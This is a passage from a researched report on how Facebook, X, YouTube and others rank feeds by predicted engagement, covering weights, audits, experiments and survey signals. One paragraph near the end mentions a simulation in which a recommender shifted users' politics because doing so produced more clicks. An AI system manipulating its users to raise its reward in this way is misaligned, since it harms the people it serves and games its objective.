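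Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the 80% figure is one party's estimate of its own output. But the admission was embarrassing, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. Outside data are consistent with their account but don't establish the cause. About 14 months after the change, data from the tracking company NewsWhip showed divisive topics such as abortion and guns rising and the "angry" reaction dominating many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the data, cautioned that such content might have risen regardless of the ranking. A risk-protection firm reported that insults and threats on Spanish political pages increased by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence.

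These publishers and parties did what the Kosovan and Macedonian page owners did with recycled posts, except that they also changed what they made.

### Repairs to the score

Facebook's staff tried to fix the metric in roughly two ways, by changing what counted as a meaningful interaction and by limiting how far a post could spread through reshares.

The angry face was the most obvious candidate for the first kind of repair. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face instead. In December 2019, a researcher pointed out that this had the opposite effect, because the ranking at the time treated an angry face as a sign that the user wanted more of the same and gave it four times the weight of a like.

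Researchers had also found by then that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation and toxic political posts than on other political content. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions in 2020, which left the angry face at 1.5 points. That autumn it lowered the angry face to zero, set "haha", "wow" and "sad" at 1, and set "love" and "care" at 2. It also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Before setting the angry face to zero, staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to a planning document from July 2020.

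In the invented example, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the political article's score from 197 points to about 182. The article still scores far higher than the baby photo because nearly all its points come from comments.

Employees also worked on the comments. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, compiled for Gizmodo by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists titles and summaries that include a plan to exclude bullying and engagement bait from the metric and a debate on whether a sticker should count as a meaningful comment. When the company announced the new emoji weights internally, employees were already discussing a new tactic, in which people posted photos and promised a discount code to anyone who commented "OK" or "Yes".

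The second set of fixes targeted reshares, among which Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of *deep reshares*, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on a part of the ranking score called *downstream MSI*. When Facebook decides whether to show Ann a post, this part raises the post's score based on the comments and shares it will probably get as it passes from Ann to her friends and on to theirs. A post may therefore appear near the top of Ann's feed mainly because other people are likely to react to it.

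Early tests showed that weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her April 2020 memo to colleagues, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is one participant's account of the meeting. If it is accurate, Facebook would repair the metric only if the repair barely lowered it. A repair that removed many angry comments would fail that test, however bad they were.

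The restriction to political and health posts also depended on software to recognize such posts, and it missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post, therefore announced a one-month test of three measures that don't require judging content: slowing posts that spread quickly through reshares, demoting posts two or more reshares deep, and removing the downstream term for all posts. The test covered most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users split among the three measures and 1% as a comparison group. The team planned to judge the results by the amount of inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by MSI and sessions.

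### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Another team at Facebook surveyed users on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Unlike most survey questions about posts, this one asks about effects on everyone. The team found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the experiment in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, published in the *New York Times* almost a year before the Haugen documents appeared.

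The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. This reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary that the *Times* reviewed, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team ran a second experiment that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

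Roose and colleagues don't report how large the drop in sessions was or how long the first test ran. People may only have missed the posts that left them wanting more, and the drop might have reversed later, as the effect of Facebook's quality terms did. The drop could also reflect a real conflict, if users enjoy posts they consider bad for the world. Session counts don't show which explanation is right, yet the drop was enough for the team to develop a weaker version.

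The evidence for other decisions from that time is what employees told reporters. Two people who knew about the discussions told the *Times* that Facebook had limited its "hate bait" detector to groups. The detector looked for posts that broke no rule but provoked floods of hateful comments. The two people said that policy staff had objected to using it on pages because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that politics was the reason. He argued that the detector could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that hostile users could spam a page with toxic comments to reduce its reach.

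Rosen's second argument is serious, because a penalty for hateful comments gives a page's enemies a new way to game the score. But the argument doesn't show what decided the matter. An internal Facebook document supports the employees on one general point, that public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking.

### Facebook's answers, and political posts since

When the documents appeared, Facebook mostly disputed how much the change mattered. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook. That is true, but the researchers made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for making divisions worse. In October 2021, a spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had always considered likes, comments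 and shares. She added that Facebook had tested three versions before launch and continually updated the formula. The weights from autumn 2020 are therefore little evidence of how the feed works today.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, came closer to agreeing with the researchers. He told the *Journal* that "like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," and that the integrity team's job was to find them. James Barnes, who had left Facebook in 2019, said that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

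Facebook had already started to change how it ranked political posts. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share them. The tests were part of an effort to show less politics, which users had asked for in surveys. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. This went further than the emoji changes because it reduced the role of comments themselves, though only for political posts.

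The company, by then called Meta, partly reversed its reduction of political content in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the reduction a blunt approach and announced that Facebook would treat political posts from people and pages a user follows more like other posts, ranking them by signals that include likes and views.

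## Twitter and X: the ranking code and what users said they wanted

Twitter published its own ranking weights, whereas Facebook's became public through internal documents that an employee took when she left. On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter put much of its recommendation code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The company renamed the platform X that July and has published newer versions of the code since, three of them in 2026. Researchers have also asked users, post by post, whether they wanted to see what the feed showed them, so outsiders can compare the ranking formula with what users say they want.

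### The formula of 2023

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the code was a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. A neural network predicted ten things a user might do with a post, and the ranking score was the usual weighted sum. Twitter revised the weights soon after the release, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* covers the revised set:

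| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to something there | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to something there | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
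| Report the post | −369 |

A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, close to the 30 to 1 ratio that Facebook chose for a "significant" comment in 2018. Some early readers saw a bigger gap. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the CSMaP research centre at New York University, equated one reply with 27 retweets, apparently based on the first version of the file.

The weights multiply probabilities, and reports are far rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to have any influence. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.369 points, which would cancel a 74% chance of a like.

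The score also contained terms unrelated to engagement. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in the code's history that the 2023 versions multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which the company sells with a subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Separate filters removed or demoted posts after ranking. X's description of the repository, *the algorithm*, gives their purposes as legal compliance, product quality, user trust and protecting revenue.

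### Five releases, one kind of objective

In 2025, X updated the old repository with about 65,000 new lines of code, many of them connecting the feed to Grok, the large language model built by Musk's AI company xAI. In January 2026 it started a new repository, in which a model derived from Grok replaced the old ranker. The earlier system relied on many hand-built descriptions of posts and users. In the guide to the new code, X (2026) claims that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the model infers what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

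X now predicts users' behaviour much better, but it still scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted actions. The guides from January and May 2026 list the same fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, clicking, watching a video and *dwelling* (pausing on a post). The four negative actions are marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. None of the fifteen resembles the test in X's own notes system, which shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

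What outsiders could learn about the weights varied from release to release.

| Release | Predictions | Weights | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10 | published | trained models, training data |
| 2025 update | 15 | all set to zero | ranking model, real weights, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | 15 | missing | weights, trained model |
| May 2026 | 15 | missing | weights, full-size trained model |
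| August 2026 | about 60 | published | Grok systems that predict rule violations |

Bekavac and Mayer's reading of the 2025 version is the most careful of these. The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from the beginning, so they started at the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it, until the trail ended inside the repository or led out of it. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something X did not publish. One was the set of 30 ranking weights, which are all zero by default and which X replaces with the actual values when the system runs. The published code therefore shows that X predicts replies, but not whether a predicted reply raises a post's ranking.

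The Grok layer was even harder to inspect. When X switches it on, it attaches 13 labels to each post, some of which are used to filter spam, gore, violence and adult content. X published the labels' names but not their definitions or the instructions it gives Grok. One label classifies a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is "used only for metrics tracking". Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that contradicts this, but they couldn't see what unpublished systems do with the label.

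The January 2026 release drew similar complaints. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it a "redacted" version of the algorithm and said such releases create a pretence of transparency. In May, X added a small trained model so that anyone could run the ranking steps on their own computer. But helloai pointed out in *X just open sourced its algorithm* that the release still left out the weights given to each predicted action. Without them, a working copy can predict how a user will respond to two posts but can't determine which one ranks higher.

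### The weights of August 2026

X published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* confirms that the release includes the parameters for weighing different signals. The individual values here deserve some caution because they come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to help read the code.

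By that account, the model now makes about sixty predictions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and the weight of a report has changed from -369 to -234. Each second that the viewer is predicted to spend on the post adds 0.004.

Two invented posts illustrate the effect of the change. The model predicts that a viewer will look at a photo for 5 seconds, with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. It predicts that the same viewer will spend 30 seconds on a quarrel, with a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report.

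| | Photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Score with the 2026 weights | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The quarrel's lead shrinks from almost four times the photo's score to a little over twice. Over a third of its 2026 score comes from viewing time, which the 2023 formula counted only when someone opened a conversation and stayed for two minutes. (This ignores all the other predictions, which could change the result.)

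After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of some posts by 0.75: those from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, to as little as a quarter of their original value. When two people follow each other, their original posts get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If the photo comes from a mutual follower and the quarrel from a stranger, the quarrel still narrowly ranks first, with a score of 0.26 against 0.22.

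X has moved away from its 2023 formula. It cut the reward for replies and now favours conversation between people who know each other, which is roughly what Facebook said it wanted in 2018. But the formula's inputs are still almost entirely predictions of users' behaviour on the platform.

### Whether the live feed runs the published code

When the company first released the code, it said outsiders could use it to work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. That is possible only if the live system matches the published code, which outsiders can't verify by reading it. Bekavac and Mayer show that readers can easily misjudge even which parts of the published code are in use. The 2025 repository still contained three ranking pipelines from 2023 that were no longer called. Their files refer to 36 settings, including a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader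 who didn't check whether the pipelines were still in use would have reported all 36 as undisclosed settings of the current feed.

Musk acknowledged the problem in July 2026, when he promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X gave outside researchers early access before the August release, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that they trained and ran the ranking model on their own. This is useful evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't show that X runs the same code.

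A proper check would run a real user's history through the published code with the production model and compare the result with the posts that user actually received. Only X has everything this requires. A tool that X launched alongside the code helps a little by letting some users download the labels that could limit their posts' reach. They can then see whether X applied a label, but not how its Grok systems predict rule violations. X keeps those systems private so that spammers can't use them to evade the rules, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking a large part of the process.

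Any match would also be temporary. On 20 October 2026, about two months after the release, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes: new models of how long people view posts and whether they read them to the end.

### "Unregretted" time

In January 2025 Musk, the owner of X, wrote on the platform that the feed's goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". He said the feed was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time users spent but not the time they were glad to have spent. He was conceding that user time was a flawed proxy, as Mosseri had at Facebook seven years earlier.

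A ranking score that pursued this goal would need some estimate of regret. Among the published predictions, those for negative actions come closest. These actions are stated preferences, and X gives at least some of them heavy weights. But they reflect annoyance with a particular post or author, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling has no reason to block anybody. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, the moreish items that extend a session past the point of value are the ones a user keeps consuming without objection.

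The August weights add 0.24 points for a predicted minute of viewing, as much as for a 48% chance of a like. A minute spent on a good essay earns the same credit as a minute spent on an infuriating thread, unless the model also predicts that the viewer will press one of the negative controls.

This doesn't prove that X ignores regret, because a company can leave regret out of the ranking score and still use it to decide which changes to launch, for example by surveying users in an A/B test. JOPR found a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, where X could collect answers about regret. The ranking code doesn't show what X does with those answers. Musk's remarks in October 2026 are weak evidence that X doesn't use regret this way, since he cited record user seconds but didn't mention how many of them people regretted.

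### A rare button as an anchor

X treats a press of "not interested" as one more action to predict and weight. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt instead used a similar control, "see less often", to work out what users' other behaviours reveal about value. They treated value as a hidden cause of the behaviour a platform can see, and tried the method on data from millions of Twitter users.

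The button serves as an *anchor*, a rare signal whose meaning is clear. In the simplest version, the method needs two assumptions. First, people press the button only on posts they don't value, though they may fail to press it on many such posts. Second, once we know whether a user values a post, the press and the user's other behaviour tell us nothing more about each other. Then, among posts that received any given kind of behaviour:

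chance of a press = chance of a press on an unvalued post × share of posts that are unvalued

Suppose users press the button on 1% of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.05% of the posts they liked, then they didn't value 5% of those posts. If they press it on 0.4% of the posts they only lingered on, then they didn't value 40% of those posts. A like is therefore much better evidence of value than lingering, and the platform has learned this from data, without anyone choosing a weight. If users actually pressed the button on 2% of the posts they don't value, both shares would be half as large, but their order would be the same.

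This approach makes good use of a signal too rare to rank by directly, and it requires the designer to say what the score is supposed to measure. The second assumption is its weak point, because people who open a post may be more likely to find the menu with the button than people who scroll past, which would make opening a post look worse than it is. Users who press such buttons may also be unusual. The anchor only captures what the user personally wants to avoid. If people mostly press "see less often" on posts by their political opponents, the inferred value of those posts falls, even if they are civil.

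Milli, Belli and Hardt judged their results mainly by whether the inferred value made sense. A later study asked users directly.

### What 806 users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for the same people. They wanted to separate two explanations for an angry feed: that users choose to follow angry accounts, and that the algorithm favors angry posts.

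Over two weeks in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its code, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while it collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers downloaded the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Both sets excluded advertisements. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each post, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, and, if the post was political, its politics.

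The study gives its results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.47 SD means a typical post from the algorithm was angrier than about two-thirds of posts in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political posts only | +0.75 |
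| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and the significant results held up after correction for testing 26 outcomes. Readers' judgments of anger or hostility could reflect their own politics, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the posts' content, and the results were similar.

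Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's posts to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that platforms keep whatever brings users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The algorithm seems to have selected for strong feeling in general, though anger rose most.

The last two rows bear most directly on whether engagement is a good proxy. Users wanted the political posts the algorithm chose less than the ones they would have seen in time order. This counts against the explanation that the algorithm showed them angrier posts because they preferred those among the mixture of accounts they followed. In Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time with the ranked feed, so for political posts, users' stated preferences conflicted with their revealed ones.

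Although the algorithm did worse on political posts, users slightly preferred its choices across all posts. This is weak support for engagement ranking, and the improvement over chronological order is small for such a complex system.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking formula. Twitter's feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed did not, so some of the difference may come from the source of the posts. Twitter's feed also included the 2023 boosts for paying subscribers. The study is strong evidence about the feed Twitter deployed, but somewhat weaker evidence that predicted engagement caused the whole difference.

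In a more recent study, Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the values expressed in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely than others to get into the algorithmic feed. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with things because they disagree with them. General values are an indirect guide to what someone wants to see in a feed, since a person may value harmony and still want news of a war. But the finding agrees with the earlier one, and it doesn't depend on participants' reactions to individual posts.

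### A feed ranked by what users said

Milli and colleagues then used the same ratings to simulate a different feed. Each participant had said whether they wanted to see more posts like each of about twenty they were shown. A "yes" counted as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1. The ten highest-rated posts made up the *stated preference* feed, with ties broken at random. If someone said yes to eight posts and was indifferent to seven, the feed would contain the eight and a random two of the seven.

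Posts in the feed ranked by users' stated preferences expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than posts in the engagement feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The posts were also less partisan and less hostile.

But the simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it removed posts by the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Its posts did not differ significantly from the engagement feed's in how they made readers feel about either party.

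This matters for the hope that surveys capture what people want on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Amanda Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. That evidence suggests that people favoured their own group on impulse but rejected the preference on reflection. In politics, many people seem to endorse favouring their own side when they stop to think. A ranking that perfectly serves each user's considered wishes could still be bad for a society that needs its citizens to hear from each other, and better surveys of individual wishes wouldn't fix that.

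A small change gave better results in the simulation. The researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility toward an out-group, rather than at random. This greatly reduced hostile posts and avoided the increase in exposure to the reader's own side. Users lose little, because the rule only chooses among posts they rated equally. However, ties are common because there are only three possible ratings, and the rule would have less effect with a finer scale.

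A serious limitation of the simulation is that it had to fill a feed of ten posts from a pool of about twenty, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained any. X considers well over a thousand posts for each timeline, so it could look for such posts. This part of the analysis was also exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses. It relied on ratings of the posts, which no platform has, so a real feed would have to predict them and would make errors.

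Other limits apply to the whole audit. The participants were younger than Twitter's users overall (53% were under 35, against 33% in a national survey) and more often Democrats. They rated every post one at a time, whereas users normally skip most posts, and twenty rounds of questions are tiring. The study also observed each feed at a single moment. If authors had already learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewarded them, those posts would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect. It would also understate the effect if the algorithm had influenced whom people follow.

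### Switching the algorithm on and off

The audit measured feelings right after single posts, and those feelings may fade within minutes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature*, reports a 2023 field experiment on whether the feed changes people over weeks. The researchers randomly assigned active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks and measured their political attitudes and behaviour. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026).

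Some participants had used the algorithmic feed before the study and others the chronological one, so the experiment could test a switch in each direction. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made participants' opinions more conservative on which policy issues mattered most, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

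Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. Users who had the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds, drawn from the accounts they followed, then continued to show much the same material. Milli and colleagues had worried about this influence on whom people follow. It means that a chronological feed isn't a clean baseline for someone who has already used the algorithm for years. It may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram detected no change in political attitudes.

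The experiment found no significant change in party identification or in *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. This conflicts with a simple reading of the audit, in which the algorithm's posts made people feel worse about the other side. The momentary reactions may not add up to a lasting change, seven weeks may be too short, or the effect may be too small for a general survey question to detect.

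The experiment shows a deployed feed changing its users in a way that then affects what they see. It doesn't show that the change raised engagement or that training selected for it, so it doesn't establish user tampering like that in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where a recommender changed people's politics because the change produced more clicks. A ranker that only predicts the next action could shift people's opinions as a side effect of showing them what they react to.

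Engagement may not be the reason for the conservative tilt. Conservative activists may have written posts that drew more replies, but the company was also multiplying the scores of paying subscribers in 2023. If those subscribers leaned right, the boost would tilt the feed regardless of what anyone clicked. Musk's critics have also long accused him of increasing the reach of accounts he agrees with, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* recounts. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't separate these causes. Researchers would need to change one part of the ranking and keep the rest the same, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later attempted with browser extensions.

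People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were also unusual, since X shows the algorithmic feed by default. Turning the algorithm on may affect a typical new user differently. X has replaced the ranking model since 2023, so the shift may differ in size or direction on the current feed.

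## Survey answers in the ranking of YouTube and Facebook Reels

Milli and colleagues needed a rating for every post to simulate a feed based on users' wishes, but people on a real platform answer questions about only a tiny share of what they see. YouTube and Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, therefore train models on the few answers they collect to predict how each viewer would rate every other video. Meta reports that ranking partly by these predictions raised both satisfaction and engagement. The two may conflict less than critics think, or Meta may have picked survey questions whose answers agree with engagement.

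### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

Surveys produce very little data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, give figures for Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company where most of them work. Kuaishou shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. A million views therefore produce a million records of how long someone watched but fewer than 100 survey answers.

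Surveys have an advantage over likes and other buttons because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. Creators therefore can't get their fans surveyed the way they can ask them to like a video. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small share of users often accounts for most engagement, and that people can game both engagement and user controls.

The timing of the question also affects which videos get rated. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers about videos that people skip immediately. In the Meta study *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked at random, including after skipped videos, although someone who left after one second has little to judge.

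People who answer also differ from people who don't. Platforms correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 frequent and 1,000 occasional users, with these invented results:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 40 | 10 |
| Answered "satisfied" | 32 | 4 |
| Weight of each answer | 25 | 100 |

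Of the 50 people who answered, 36 (72%) were satisfied. But each frequent user who answered represents 25 people and each occasional user represents 100, so the weighted share is 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues used more characteristics. They estimated each person's chance of answering from age, region, activity and time on the platform, then chose weights that evened out the differences on all of these.

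The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer, and they may not be. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate satisfaction from the transcripts of customer-service sessions, including those that customers never rated. The estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 sessions in which customers had answered a survey and 2.91 for the other 8,343. The gap suggests that survey answers can overstate satisfaction, although customer service differs from a video feed and the researchers could check their estimates only where a rating existed.

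Randomized tests don't remove this problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) shows that when a survey is optional, the change under test can affect who answers as well as how they feel. If a new feed annoys some people so much that they ignore the survey, average satisfaction among those who answer may go up.

A partial safeguard is to check whether the results hold for people who never answered. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that also estimates who will submit an answer. After its platform launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These gains are small, but reports and dislikes don't depend on users' willingness to answer surveys.

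### What the model learns from

A survey model usually predicts answers from signals already in the ranking score. Meta's model for Reels takes as inputs the main ranker's predictions (the chance of a like, a share and so on), along with some features of the user and the video. It might learn that people who are likely to finish a video and follow its creator tend to say the video suits them, while long viewing alone is a weaker sign of this. In effect, training on survey answers sets new weights for predicted behaviour, which engineers would otherwise have chosen.

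If two videos have the same predicted viewer behaviours and match on every other feature the ranker uses, the survey model will give them the same score, even if viewers would regret watching one of them.

Kuaishou builds survey answers more deeply into its ranker. The behaviour records would swamp the answers if the two were simply mixed, so Li and colleagues give the answers a small set of parameters of their own. A second step, borrowed from the training of language models, pushes the main ranker to place videos that satisfied a viewer above videos that didn't. They report that the method improved satisfaction measures in live tests, and the company now uses it.

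Li and colleagues also found that people had engaged with a video more than they usually do when they said they were satisfied with it, and less when they said they were dissatisfied. They take this as a sign that the answers are valid, but if answers matched behaviour perfectly, the survey would add no information. Bakhshi and colleagues found little overlap between answers to their question and any single engagement signal, and they count that as an advantage. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is conclusive, because a low overlap could also mean that people answer carelessly.

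### How much the survey has to weigh

The predicted survey answer can be added to the ranking score as another weighted term. Posts A and B from the first section score 0.25 and 0.79 when comments are weighted at 15. If the survey model gives A a 0.7 chance of satisfying the viewer and B a 0.3 chance, each unit of survey weight adds 0.7 to A's score and 0.3 to B's. That reduces B's lead of 0.54 by 0.4 per unit, so A ranks above B once the survey weight exceeds 0.54 ÷ 0.4 = 1.35.

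| Survey weight | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.79 | B |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.09 | B |
| 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.20 | tie |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.39 | A |

A satisfaction weight of 1.35 can affect the ranking even though a comment has a weight of 15, because comments are rarer than satisfied viewers. The second row is the most relevant to real platforms. The model predicts that A is more than twice as likely as B to satisfy the viewer, but the feed still shows B first. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it ranks by satisfaction even if the order of the feed barely changes.

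### What practitioners agreed on

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the use of surveys as ranking signals is "far from pervasive". The two findings are compatible because the institute's review also covers small services, such as the non-profit platform Sparkable, and these can collect far fewer answers than large platforms can.

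One platform reported that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation. Such weak predictions can still be useful because a feed picks a few items out of many. If a platform picked the ten videos with the highest predictions out of 1,000, viewers' answers for those ten would be about half a standard deviation above average, assuming that predictions and answers both follow a bell curve. Several platforms said that the same model works better for some users than for others, or on some subjects than on others (their example was cats and politics).

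The wording of survey questions changes the answers a lot. People often respond significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it hardly separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

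Because wording matters so much, a company can also look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. This isn't necessarily bad, since a demotion that users' answers support has more legitimacy than one that rests on a policy team's judgment, but the survey then serves a decision the company had already made.

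Ranking by predicted survey answers can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "worth your time" when it ranked political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. People's satisfaction with a platform as a whole is much harder to change. Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions, one of its largest ranking changes, raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5% in one 2018 test, and the effects in other large samples were barely significant or not significant. Better ratings for single videos may therefore never improve people's opinion of the app.

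Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that some of their other surveys did not. In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

### YouTube's route from clicks to valued watch time

YouTube has given the longest public account of a platform replacing one proxy with another. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, wrote that the company in its early years treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. In his example of what went wrong, a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video and gets the same thing, adding a click each time.

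In 2012, YouTube began to use watch time, which fixed the Wimbledon problem, and views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow presents the change as putting viewers first. At the time, YouTube also gave creators a commercial reason: the average household spent several hours a day watching television, so the site still had "a lot of growing to do". When YouTube extended the change to its search results that October, it summed up the tests as "less clicking, more watching". It added that channels should benefit if their videos kept people watching across the site, which gave creators a new target.

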